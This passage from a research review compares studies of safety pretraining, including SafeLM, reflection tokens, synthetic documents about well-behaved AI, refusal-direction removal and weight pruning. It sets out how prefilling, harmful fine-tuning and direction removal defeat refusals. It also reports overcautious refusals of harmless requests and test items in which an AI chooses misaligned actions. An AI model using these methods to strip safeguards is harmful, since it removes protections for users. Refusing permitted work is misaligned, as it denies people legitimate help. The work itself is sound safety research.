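| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
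| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Training on the safest pages alone made the model slightly less safe than the control. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Adding moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, less than the rewritten pages (10.2) or the refusals (8.5), although they credit it with the largest gain. The order may matter, since whichever kind of data is added last has less left to improve. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unmodified data and 42.9% with the full mixture, so a loss of general ability doesn't explain the lower attack success rate.

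After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% when the warning token was in both the pretraining and instruction-tuning data, compared with about 30% for a model with ordinary pretraining and the token only in instruction tuning.

Some of these figures may depend on SafeBeam. Those in the table should not, because they concern changes to the text alone, and SafeBeam only works with a model that has learned the warning token. Maini and colleagues do not specify the decoding method when they discuss the 8% and 30% figures, or the base model's 11%, though they report that SafeLM's base model was much safer than the control with and without SafeBeam. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the warning token is substantially less effective without SafeBeam. The most cautious estimate of the effect of the pretraining data alone is therefore the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%. The fall to 8.4%, Maini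 and colleagues' main result, may include the effect of the decoding method.

### Continuing a harmful text

The base-model test is relevant to token depth because its prompts have already started a harmful text, so the model is past the opening that post-trained refusal mostly protects. A model that still avoids harm must have learned something that affects its later predictions. The difference between 11% and 44% is some evidence that SafeLM did.

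The evidence is indirect because each completion is judged only as a whole, which doesn't show at which position SafeLM's predictions depart from the control's, or for how many tokens. A direct measurement would compare the two models token by token, as Qi and colleagues did for post-trained models.

Maini and colleagues made their test prompts by converting existing harmful requests into text for the model to complete. A request about picking locks might become "To open a lock without leaving marks, first", which commits the text to the subject but contains no instructions. Such prompts resemble a prefilling attack with a short opening. They would test whether safety lasts beyond the first few tokens, but not whether it remains after 50 or 100 tokens of harmful instructions.

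The rates also vary a lot between studies. *Beyond Safe Data* reports an ASR of 9.89% on the same prompts for an ordinary base model with SafeLM's size and architecture, slightly lower than the 11% for SafeLM itself. That model was trained on 100 billion tokens, all from educational web pages, instead of 600 billion, and a different judge probably assessed whether its completions were harmful. Comparing rates across papers is therefore not informative, though comparing a pretraining-aligned model with its own control still is.

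The same researchers also tested the instruction-tuned SafeLM with prefilling, which tests depth more directly. When given the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, roughly five tokens, SafeLM often complied, as did their ordinary control. For example, when asked how to evade taxes and given the start of a numbered list, SafeLM went on to describe offshore accounts. Whatever depth the base model's safety had, it did not reliably protect the finished assistant after the first few tokens. Instruction tuning may have masked that safety with an ordinary refusal at the start of the answer, or the base model's safety may never have been very deep.

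### When safety data enters pretraining

According to the Outer Onion Hypothesis, safety learned early becomes part of a model's core. If so, safety data should work best from the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using SafeLM's data and model size. Some models used the SafeLM mixture from the start, while others trained on safe pages only and switched to the mixture after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never.

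With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, switching at 20% gave the lowest attack success rate. But with SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages.

The ranking changed again under attacks with optimized adversarial suffixes. The timing of the switch made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were much more robust than those that switched immediately or never.

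Sam and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a model may need stable representations of language before safety can become part of them, and that very early safety data could lead to shallow heuristics. If they are right, safety needs some earlier learning to build on before it can become deeply embedded, and the very first data isn't the most deeply embedded. A simpler explanation for the advantage of starting early with SafeBeam is that more practice with the warning token makes its probability a better estimate of harm.

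The experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Starting the SafeLM mixture immediately gives the model 600 billion tokens of it, starting at 20% of training gives it 480 billion, and starting at 60% gives it 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That is a good argument against the idea that more is always better, but an ideal amount somewhere in between would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. One could check by giving a model 240 billion tokens of the mixture at the beginning and safe pages afterwards.

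### What the probes measure

Sam and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the models' activations to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a score w·x + b, where x is the final-layer activation at the page's last token. They trained it on 500 pages of each kind and measured its success on other pages by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe page scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

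Earlier starts gave a higher AUC. The effect was slight without the warning token and clearer with it. The first and 13th layers showed similar trends, though the two kinds of page were easier to separate in the final layer.

A linear probe classifies pages along a single direction w, so a high AUC means that one direction is enough to tell them apart. Early safety data may have made the pages easier to separate along that direction without making safety more pervasive.

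A probe's AUC can't show whether the difference between safe and unsafe pages lies along one direction or several. Suppose two models have activations that vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In model A, all unsafe pages lie 2 units further along one direction than safe pages do. Model B has four equally common kinds of unsafe page, each 4 units further along its own direction, perpendicular to the other three. The best single direction for model B is an equal mixture of the four, and every unsafe page lies 4 × 0.5 = 2 units further along it. The AUC is therefore about 0.92 for both models. Removing the probe's direction leaves no difference between safe and unsafe pages in model A, but in model B each kind of unsafe page still differs from safe pages by about 3.5 of its original 4 units.

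The warning token gives a specific reason to expect something like model A. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the normalized final state with a fixed vector for that token. To predict the warning token in unsafe text and nowhere else, the model must move the final states of unsafe text along that token's vector. This would make unsafe pages easier to separate in the final layer, as Sam and colleagues found. This effect can't be the full explanation, because the first and middle layers showed a similar trend.

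The probes also measure recognition of harmful web pages rather than refusal. Wei and colleagues could detect harmfulness almost anywhere in Llama-2 chat, even though its refusals depended on few of its weights.

### Safety reflections in pretraining

SafeLM's warning tokens sit at random positions, so one can appear before the harmful words it is meant to flag. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the researchers instead split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words and ended every segment with a verdict on the text just before it. A small safety classifier supplied the verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The researchers followed each unsafe verdict with the end-of-text token so that the model would learn to stop there.

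The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Its instruction-tuning data contained the same reflections, which started with a verdict on the user's request. Adding reflections to pretraining, instead of using them only in instruction tuning, raised the share of harmful replies that the model recognized from 80.35% to 91.22%. Precision, the share of its "Unsafe" verdicts that were correct, fell from 97.75% to 94.89%. In models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the version without pretraining reflections improved quickly with size but did not catch up with the version that had them.

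Prefilling attacks on all four combinations show how much the two stages depend on each other:

| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in instruction tuning | Harmful answers after prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.24% |
| Yes | No | 65.45% |
| No | Yes | 17.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.47% |

Pretraining with reflections made the base model much safer, but it gave no protection against prefilling when instruction tuning left reflections out. Safety in a base model can thus stop affecting behavior after ordinary post-training, which doesn't fit the idea of a safe core that survives any later training. *Beyond Safe Data* attributes the loss to the large difference between web text and instruction data.

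Results from fine-tuning attacks at first seem to be stronger evidence in favor of pretraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model trained with reflections in both pretraining and instruction tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost zero. Its ASR also stayed low as the researchers fine-tuned it on a growing number of harmful exchanges, while the version with reflections only in instruction tuning soon stopped producing them. The ASR of SafeLM and of the ordinary control rose above 75%, and SafeLM's was still above 60% with SafeBeam.

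In these tests, the attacker can fine-tune only through the developer's service. For every model, the researchers mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the attacker's data. They also made the reflection model start each reply with the token that opens a reflection. Removing both measures raised the reflection model's attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.50% after harmful fine-tuning.

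Much of the model's durability therefore depended on a few examples and one token. The reflections appear throughout a reply, so in one sense this safeguard is far deeper than an opening refusal, but fine-tuning could disable it by training the model to stop producing them. The researchers removed the examples and the token together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Text about well-behaved AI

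SafeLM and the reflection model learned about harmful content. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead wanted to change how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. For one version, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.

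The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. One question asks whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503.

On questions that the added documents covered, the control model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on those documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had not just memorized the situations. A model trained with most text about AI filtered out, and no documents added, chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the covered questions.

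All versions then went through identical instruction tuning and preference optimization. Afterwards, on the first set, the control made misaligned choices 34.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with the added documents. A system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered these rates to 33.5% and 9.3%.

What the model learned in pretraining clearly persisted, but post-training may have done little to change it. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in post-training mainly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, while their questions covered topics such as deception and power-seeking. They also trained only one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a choice.

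The synthetic documents also worked when they were added late. Another model was trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which came from these documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the model trained on about ten times as many of them throughout.

The effects of pretraining data also did not always last through post-training. Spreading documents about badly behaved AI through pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model's rate was 26.9%, lower than the control's. When the same kind of document came only near the end of pretraining, the rate stayed at about 45% after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they mention earlier work in which early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier to suppress in post-training.

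They also report that the benefits of the well-behaved documents survived benign tampering with the model's capabilities. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

### From survival to distribution

A concentrated safeguard can outlast a distributed one because it is stronger. For example, if one direction raises the log-odds that a model refuses from 0 to 10 and fine-tuning subtracts 3, the log-odds are still 7 and the model refuses 99.9% of the time. In another model, 100 components might each add 0.02, raising the log-odds from 0 to 2. If fine-tuning subtracts 0.03 from each component, the log-odds fall to −1 and the refusal rate falls from 88% to 27%.

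Pretraining could strengthen a safeguard simply because it involves more training. SafeLM's training included safety data throughout 600 billion tokens, far more than a typical round of instruction tuning uses. Maini and colleagues compared adding the warning token in pretraining with adding it in instruction tuning, which changed both the stage and the amount of training. A fair test would use the same number of examples in both stages. The closest to this is the late version from Tice and colleagues, in which the trained behavior persisted about as well with a tenth of the documents. That behavior, at least, did not require a very large amount of data or an early start.

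Safety may survive fine-tuning better if a model learns it in varied contexts. Fine-tuning on school mathematics changes a model most in contexts that resemble school mathematics, so safety learned in podcasts, lectures, dialogues and articles may keep working in contexts that the fine-tuning hardly affects. The frequency of safety reflections in the training text also seems to have some effect. When a smaller model from *Beyond Safe Data* was trained with reflections every 100 words, 21% of its answers were harmful after prefilling, compared with 33% for reflections every 1,000 words. However, an interval of 300 words did worse than either, at 39%. Even varied and frequent training could still strengthen a single direction instead of spreading safety through the weights.

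SafeLM may instead have learned less about causing harm, since its most harmful pretraining pages were turned into refusals. A small experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* shows how easily a model can appear safe because it lacks harmful knowledge. The researchers invented a world of drugs and health effects, and counted an answer as harmful only if it told the user which drug causes a given bad effect. When they removed every mention of bad effects from pretraining, the ASR stayed close to zero even after fine-tuning, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. When they removed only the direct answers to harmful questions, accuracy held, but after fine-tuning the model still answered 43% of those questions by inferring the answers from harmless statements about side effects.

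Ignorance of harmful material doesn't explain SafeLM's results very well. The model trained only on the safest pages should have known the least about harm, yet it had the highest attack success rate after benign fine-tuning. SafeLM also complied with most harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge counted even vague or partial willingness as compliance, so the answers may not have contained working instructions.

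A simpler explanation is that benign fine-tuning removes both models' post-trained refusals, so they behave like their base models again. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining when trained further. The attack success rates (ASR) from Maini and colleagues are consistent with this. The control's ASR was 44% as a base model and 38.8% after fine-tuning, while SafeLM's was 11% and then about 8%. The prompts differed between the two stages, and the decoding may have too, so the match could be a coincidence. But if this explanation is right, SafeLM's post-trained refusals are as fragile as other models' and its advantage comes from a safer base model, which would support the onion picture of durability.

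SafeLM's best result could even be an example of a concentrated safeguard that survives fine-tuning. If the 8% figure relies on the SafeBeam decoding method, what survived is the model's tendency to give the warning token a higher probability in unsafe text. That tendency could depend largely on one direction in the final layer, the vector for that token.

SafeLM may also have a lower ASR partly because it refuses more requests in general. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. But in tests for *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM answered 88.7% of ordinary requests helpfully, compared with 93.7% for the control, and followed precise instructions about half as often as the control. It refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. Arditi and colleagues got similar refusals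 from ordinary chat models by adding a single direction to the activations. If SafeLM's caution also depends on one direction, removing that direction should make it comply with requests it now refuses.

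## Removing the refusal direction from the SafeLM checkpoints

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) ran this test by removing a refusal direction from six versions of SafeLM ("abliteration" is another name for direction removal). The version with the most extensive changes to its pretraining data lost the fewest refusals. They infer that its safety signal is more widely spread than in the other versions. This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test on a pretraining-aligned model, but the result has several other possible explanations.

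### Ten models and their edited copies

The six versions come from the series that Maini and colleagues trained to compare kinds of pretraining data.

| Version | Web pages | Refusal dialogues | Warning token | Instruction-tuning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unmodified | No | No | v4 |
| Safe pages | Score 0 only | No | No | v4 |
| Rewriting | Score 0 and rewritten pages | No | No | v4 |
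| Rewriting and token | Score 0 and rewritten pages | No | Yes | v4 |
| Rewriting and refusals | Score 0 and rewritten pages | Yes | No | v4 |
| Full recipe | Score 0 and rewritten pages | Yes | Yes | v9 |

The labels in the last column are part of the models' file names. None of those names includes a term for the moral education data, so "full recipe" here may not include that data.

Agnihotri and colleagues added four widely used open models for comparison (SmolLM2 1.7B, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B). They tested each of the ten models with and without the edit, which made 20 systems. The edit projects the refusal direction out of the activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, which gave 2,000 replies.

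Several language models judged whether each reply was a refusal. Some of them were also among the tested models, but GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b served only as judges. To check the judges, two people labeled each of 200 replies, out of 2,000, without seeing which model had written it. A further step resolved their disagreements. This is a reasonable check on the judges overall, but it averages only ten replies per system, so it could easily miss a judge that misread the style of one checkpoint.

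### What the edit changed

Removing the direction generally made models refuse fewer harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed mostly low, which matters because a model that refused everything would also appear unaffected by the edit. Among the SafeLM versions, the one trained with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals of harmful prompts, and the one trained with rewriting alone lost many.

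The control makes the comparison stronger because it also went through safety instruction tuning, so it shows what the edit does to ordinary post-trained refusal in a model of the same size. The last four versions in the table form a small factorial design, with every combination of refusal dialogues and warning token added to the same web pages. In principle, comparing them can show whether the two ingredients protect refusal separately or only together.

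With 50 harmful prompts, however, only large differences are informative. Suppose an edited model refuses 45 of them. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying refusal rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For an observed share p among n prompts, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A model that refuses 40 of the 50 has an interval from about 67% to 89%, which overlaps the first considerably.

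Differences in losses between recipes are also uncertain. If the edit removes 5 of one model's 50 refusals and 10 of another's, the losses differ by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. If it removes 5 and 25, the difference is 40 points, with a margin of about 16. So a large gap between the full recipe and rewriting alone could be real, even though the order of versions with similar losses is uncertain. Using more judges doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all read replies to the same prompts.

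Agnihotri and colleagues give no error bars, explaining in their checklist for the NeurIPS conference that these would have been too expensive. That is fair if they mean training each recipe several times to measure how much the result varies between training runs. But a Wilson interval can be computed from the counts alone, and more prompts would have been cheap to judge, since GPT-5 labeled all 2,000 replies for about five dollars.

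### Refusing and being harmless

The judges' instructions define a refusal as a reply that clearly declines the request or redirects the user to general safety advice without fulfilling it. Any attempt to fulfill the request, even partially, counts as a non-refusal. The judges must also ignore whether the request is harmful. A fall in refusals therefore doesn't show how much harmful content the edited models produced.

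This affects some SafeLM versions more than others. After the edit, a model trained on rewritten pages might answer a question about making a weapon with a short lecture on the weapon's history and the laws against it. A judge could reasonably label that reply a partial attempt to answer, although it contains no instructions. The version with rewriting alone might then lose most of its refusals while remaining fairly harmless.

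The full recipe has the opposite advantage because it includes training on refusals, which are what the judges count. Its smaller drop in refusals may show only that refusal dialogues make refusals more persistent, a narrower finding than that the combination of ingredients spreads safety through the weights. Also counting harmful replies, as Arditi and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two.

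### Differences in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues included refusal examples in the instruction tuning of all six versions to measure what safety pretraining adds to ordinary post-training. The refusal direction that Agnihotri and colleagues removed may therefore come mainly from instruction tuning.

If so, the edit removed post-trained refusal, and some of the refusals that remained in the full-recipe model may come from its pretraining. That would be little evidence about whether the remaining safety is spread out or concentrated, because the pretrained part could also depend on a single direction, different from the one removed. Testing models from before instruction tuning would give clearer evidence, although base models refuse less reliably and would need different prompts.

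The instruction tuning also differed between versions. According to Maini and colleagues, models that had seen the warning token in pretraining received additional examples with the token in instruction tuning, at a rate of 10%, while the rest of the mixture stayed the same. The file names suggest that Agnihotri and colleagues compared models from both groups. Five checkpoints are labeled "mix_ift_v4", and only the full recipe is labeled "mix_ift_v9". Its name also ends in "metamix3p", which may refer to the added examples. The names don't show what changed between v4 and v9, but the full recipe resisted best and is the only version with a different label, so its advantage could come partly from post-training.

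This also undermines the factorial comparison. The version with rewriting and the warning token is labeled v4, so the full recipe adds refusal dialogues to it and apparently changes the instruction tuning too. The project's public collection, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes a v9 model that seems to be a better match, since its name indicates rewritten pages and the warning token but no refusal dialogues. Comparing that model with the full recipe would come closer to isolating the effect of the dialogues.

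The paper's conclusion about models that rely on refusal training alone can't be repaired in the same way. Every checkpoint with refusal dialogues in its pretraining data also had filtered and rewritten web pages, so none of them isolates the effect of the dialogues. The closest is the control, which had ordinary pretraining and refusal examples in post-training, but it differs from a model pretrained with refusal dialogues alone in both the stage and the amount of refusal data. Researchers can use it to study conventional refusal training, but not to predict what refusal data would do in pretraining.

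### The direction itself

Agnihotri and colleagues describe a calculation that replaces the usual difference in means with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. As printed, their method first subtracts the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones. Both classes then have an average of zero, so the difference between their averages is gone before PCA begins.

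Consider activations with only two coordinates:

- The harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (3, 0).
- The harmless prompts give (0, 1) and (0, −1), with an average of (0, 0).

The difference in means is (3, 0), so the standard method would remove the horizontal direction. Both classes would then consist of the same points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and would be indistinguishable. Centering each class on its own mean instead also moves the harmful points to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the same as the harmless points. All the remaining variation is vertical, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Removing this direction from the original activations leaves the harmful points at (3, 0) and the harmless ones at (0, 0), as far apart as their averages were before.

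Subtracting one common mean from all four points would avoid the problem in this example. The common mean is (1.5, 0), so the centered points are (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). Their variance is 2.25 horizontally and 1 vertically, so PCA returns the horizontal direction. This is still less dependable than a difference of means. If the vertical coordinates were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the vertical variance would be 4 and PCA would again return the wrong direction.

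The program that was run may differ from the printed description. The edit lowered refusals in most of the models, which removing a direction unrelated to refusal would be unlikely to do. In a residual stream with 2,000 dimensions, removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/2,000 of the signal along the refusal direction. The released code should show whether the error is in the description or the method. It is in the description if the code subtracts a common mean or uses the difference between class means, and in the method if the code subtracts a separate mean from each class.

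The printed method could still find part of the refusal direction if some harmful prompts provoke a stronger refusal signal than others. For example, if the harmful points are (4, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) and the harmless points are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), the averages are the same as before, but the harmful points now also vary horizontally. With each class centered separately, the first principal component is about (0.85, 0.53), and removing it eliminates about 72% of the horizontal difference between the classes.

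If the program does what the paper describes, the edit works best on models whose refusal signal varies a lot from one harmful prompt to the next. If a model responds to every harmful prompt with the same strong signal, the edit would largely miss its refusal direction. The model's safety would then appear to be widely spread because its refusal signal is consistent. One could compare activations to check whether the full recipe produces a more consistent signal than the other versions.

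Qwen3 lost no refusals after the edit, which is another reason to doubt that the edit was equally effective on every model. By the reasoning Agnihotri and colleagues apply to SafeLM, Qwen3 should have the most widely spread safety of the ten models. That would be surprising, because Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in four earlier Qwen chat models by removing a single direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues did the same in Qwen 2.5. Qwen3 may differ from its predecessors, but a poorly chosen direction is the simpler explanation. If the edit missed the refusal direction in Qwen3, it may also have missed part of it in the model trained with the full SafeLM recipe.

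### Why refusal might outlast one direction

If the calculation was sound and instruction tuning made no difference, the model trained with the full recipe might refuse through several directions. This explanation is the closest to what Agnihotri and colleagues propose. It is plausible because the model learned to decline twice, first in dialogues between named people during pretraining and then as an assistant during instruction tuning, and may have developed partly separate mechanisms. Removing a second and then a third direction, and checking each time how many refusals remain, would test this. Having several directions would not by itself distinguish the model from ordinary chat models, in which Wollschläger and colleagues also found several.

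A single direction can also survive because researchers estimated it imprecisely. Take two models in which refusal depends entirely on one direction out of 2,000. In the first, harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 units apart along it, and in the second they lie 5 units apart. Assume that individual activations also vary at random by 1 unit in every direction, and that researchers average over 100 prompts of each kind. The random part of the difference in means then has a squared length of about 2,000 × 2/100 = 40. The share of the refusal signal that the edit removes is the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction:

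- First model: 10² / (10² + 40) ≈ 71%
- Second model: 5² / (5² + 40) ≈ 38%

The same procedure removes nearly twice as large a share in the first model as in the second, although refusal is equally concentrated in both. These percentages are only illustrative, because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. But they show why one has to report how well the estimated direction separates the two kinds of prompts in each checkpoint before comparing how many refusals the checkpoints lost.

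The model may also compute refusal somewhere the edit doesn't reach. The direction that carries the refusal signal may differ between layers. If an early layer has already written the decision to refuse into a different part of the residual stream, removing the original direction later changes little. Refusal could still come from a small group of attention heads, and would then be concentrated even though this edit didn't remove it. Repeating the test with directions from different layers would show whether the choice of layer explains the result.

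None of these explanations determines how many weights refusal depends on. Measuring that requires removing weights, whereas this edit changes the signal only after the weights have produced it. The model trained with the full recipe could therefore use more directions than the control and still depend on fewer weights.

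## Pruning harmful-response weights at each stage of OLMo-3's training

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed weights and compared successive stages of one model's training. But they looked for weights that support harmful answers, not refusals. Refusal that is easy to remove is a safety weakness because an attacker can cut it out, whereas an easily removed ability to write harmful answers would help safety because a developer could delete it and keep the rest of the model.

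### A score with a sign

Wei and colleagues had scored each weight by the absolute value of w · ∂L/∂w. Orgad and colleagues drop the absolute value:

I(w) = average over the examples of w · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on a harmful answer, and setting a weight w to zero changes L by about −I(w). If w is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, the score I(w) is −0.1. Setting w to zero then raises the loss, so the weight supports the harmful answer. If the derivative is +0.5, the score is +0.1 and setting w to zero makes the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with strongly negative scores.

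Keeping the sign also changes the effect of averaging. A weight that scores −0.1 on one harmful answer and +0.1 on another averages zero, but its average absolute value is 0.1. The signed score therefore favors weights that help with many harmful answers over weights that matter only for particular ones.

To get harmful answers, the researchers disabled refusal in each chat model and recorded its replies to 412 AdvBench requests. They gave each base model the first ten tokens of the matching chat model's harmful answer and had it generate the rest. They used another 412 examples, all ordinary instructions, to identify the weights to preserve. They took the absolute value of the scores from these examples, because a weight can matter to general ability whether its score is positive or negative. They then applied set-difference pruning, with a cut-off q for the harmful scores and p for importance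 to ordinary tasks.

Varying p and q gives a trade-off curve between harmfulness and general ability. StrongREJECT, a classifier, scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to how willing and how specific an answer is. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stands in for ability. If the two depend on the same weights, they fall together in roughly a straight line. If they depend on different weights, harmfulness falls well before accuracy does. The curve can be summarized by the largest share of harmfulness that pruning removes within a budget b of lost accuracy:

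R(b) = the maximum of 1 − H(p,q)/H₀ over all settings with U₀ − U(p,q) ≤ b

H and U are harmfulness and accuracy after pruning, and H₀ and U₀ are their values before it. For example, if harmfulness falls from 0.70 to 0.35 while accuracy falls by 0.04, and no other setting within the budget reduces harmfulness further, then R(0.05) is 50%.

### What pruning removed

The main experiments used three chat models, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. Orgad and colleagues report that pruning about 0.0005% of the parameters was enough, or about 40,000 weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. If their cut-offs for q are fractions, they allow pruning of at most 0.0007% of the weights in Qwen2.5 32B, 0.001% in Qwen2.5 14B and 0.004% in Llama, before excluding the weights that ordinary tasks need.

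On HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests, pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness under a prefilling attack from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen 14B's from 0.17 to zero. TriviaQA accuracy fell by about 0.04 in both. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmfulness less, especially in the Qwen models.

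A stronger attack disables refusal and then prefills the answer. Under this attack, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning therefore weakened the models' ability to generate harmful answers to new requests but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of this ability, although some of the recovered answers were formatted as instructions but had little usable content.

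TriviaQA also doesn't measure some of the damage. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. Qwen 14B still answered nearly all of them but began 73% of its replies with an apology. Many of the pruned models' replies to harmful requests were garbled or repeated a single character. Pruning these weights seems to break a model's writing on topics it learned to refuse and on some related harmless topics.

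### Many kinds of harm, but not factual knowledge

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights selected using answers from one category of harm, such as malware, substantially reduced harmful answers in all other categories, such as hate speech. They excluded examples that belonged to both the selection and test categories. The sets of weights for different harm categories also overlapped more with each other than with a set for answering trivia questions.

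This shared set doesn't cover every kind of bad behavior, since the same pruning only occasionally reduced the emergent misalignment that follows narrowly harmful fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues could reduce this misalignment, but they had to use the narrow examples to select which weights to prune.

The result for harmfulness would be uninteresting if their method could remove any ability. To check this, they tried to remove factual knowledge, choosing weights by how much they supported answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As factual accuracy fell, harmful generation fell roughly in proportion. They found no setting that removed the facts without affecting the model's other abilities.

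This control is useful but lopsided. StrongREJECT gives high scores only to answers with specific information, so a model that has forgotten facts should also score lower on harmfulness, whereas a model can answer trivia questions without being able to write malware. A narrower comparison, such as the ability to write recipes or legal letters, would better show whether harmfulness is unusually separable. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may also be separable.

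### Few weights across many layers

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether pruning within a short run of layers would be enough. They pruned only the previously selected weights that fell within a continuous range of layers, and looked for the shortest range that came within 0.05 of the effect of pruning across the whole model.

For refusal, they found that a short range of layers was enough in all three models: five of 32 in Llama, six of 48 in Qwen 14B and seven of 64 in Qwen 32B. Harmful generation required 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and pruning the best range of eight left the model's harmfulness at 0.61. No half of the layers was enough in either Qwen model.

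Harmful generation thus depends on a small fraction of the weights, spread across layers. The scores from Qwen 14B also suggest some redundancy, since the model could apparently still write harmful answers when the selected weights were intact in either half of its layers. Pruning only the first half left a score of 0.70 and pruning only the second half left 0.63, while pruning both lowered it to 0.13.

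The contrast with refusal is less certain, because the researchers used different methods to remove refusal and harmful generation. For refusal, they used Wei and colleagues' method, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method deletes for harmful generation. If those weights are spread evenly over Llama's layers, five layers contain about 400 times as many as the researchers deleted from the whole model to remove harmful generation. Pruning a few layers that heavily may do damage that deleting a handful of weights per layer can't. A matched test would delete similar numbers of weights for both behaviors.

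The weights behind harmful answers mostly differ from those behind refusal. Their Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was below 0.033. Two sets of 1,000 weights with an index of 0.033 would share about 64. So even a precise map of the weights behind harmful answers would not show how many weights refusal depends on.

### Base models and their chat versions

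The comparison across training stages used the prefilling attack and 100 AdvBench requests that were not used to select weights. The table shows the share of harmfulness that pruning removed while lowering accuracy by at most 0.05. The last column comes from a keyword search that counts both refusals and warnings, such as that something is illegal.

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Harmfulness removed | Refusals or warnings, before and after |
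|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.66 | 47.5% | 19%, 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, chat | 0.58 | 92.2% | 35%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.59 | 93.5% | 48%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 0.17 | 96.3% | 87%, 99% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.55 | 18.3% | 23%, 13% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.70 | 65.5% | 40%, 83% |

In Llama, post-training made harmful generation much easier to separate from factual accuracy. Doubling the accuracy budget to 0.10 raised the base model's figure only to 57.2%, and doubling it again didn't raise it further. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the ability to write harmful answers was evidently hard to separate from other abilities.

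Pruning may have reduced harmfulness either by damaging the model's ability to write harmful answers or by making it refuse more often. The rising refusal rates in the table make the second explanation a serious possibility, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the test on the chat models with refusal disabled. Within the same budget, pruning still removed 82.3% of harmfulness in Llama and 95.2% in Qwen 14B, but only 12.2% in Mistral. Mistral is a rough control because its developers tuned it to follow instructions without explicit safety training. In its case, instruction tuning alone did not make the ability to write harmful answers separable.

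### OLMo-3, stage by stage

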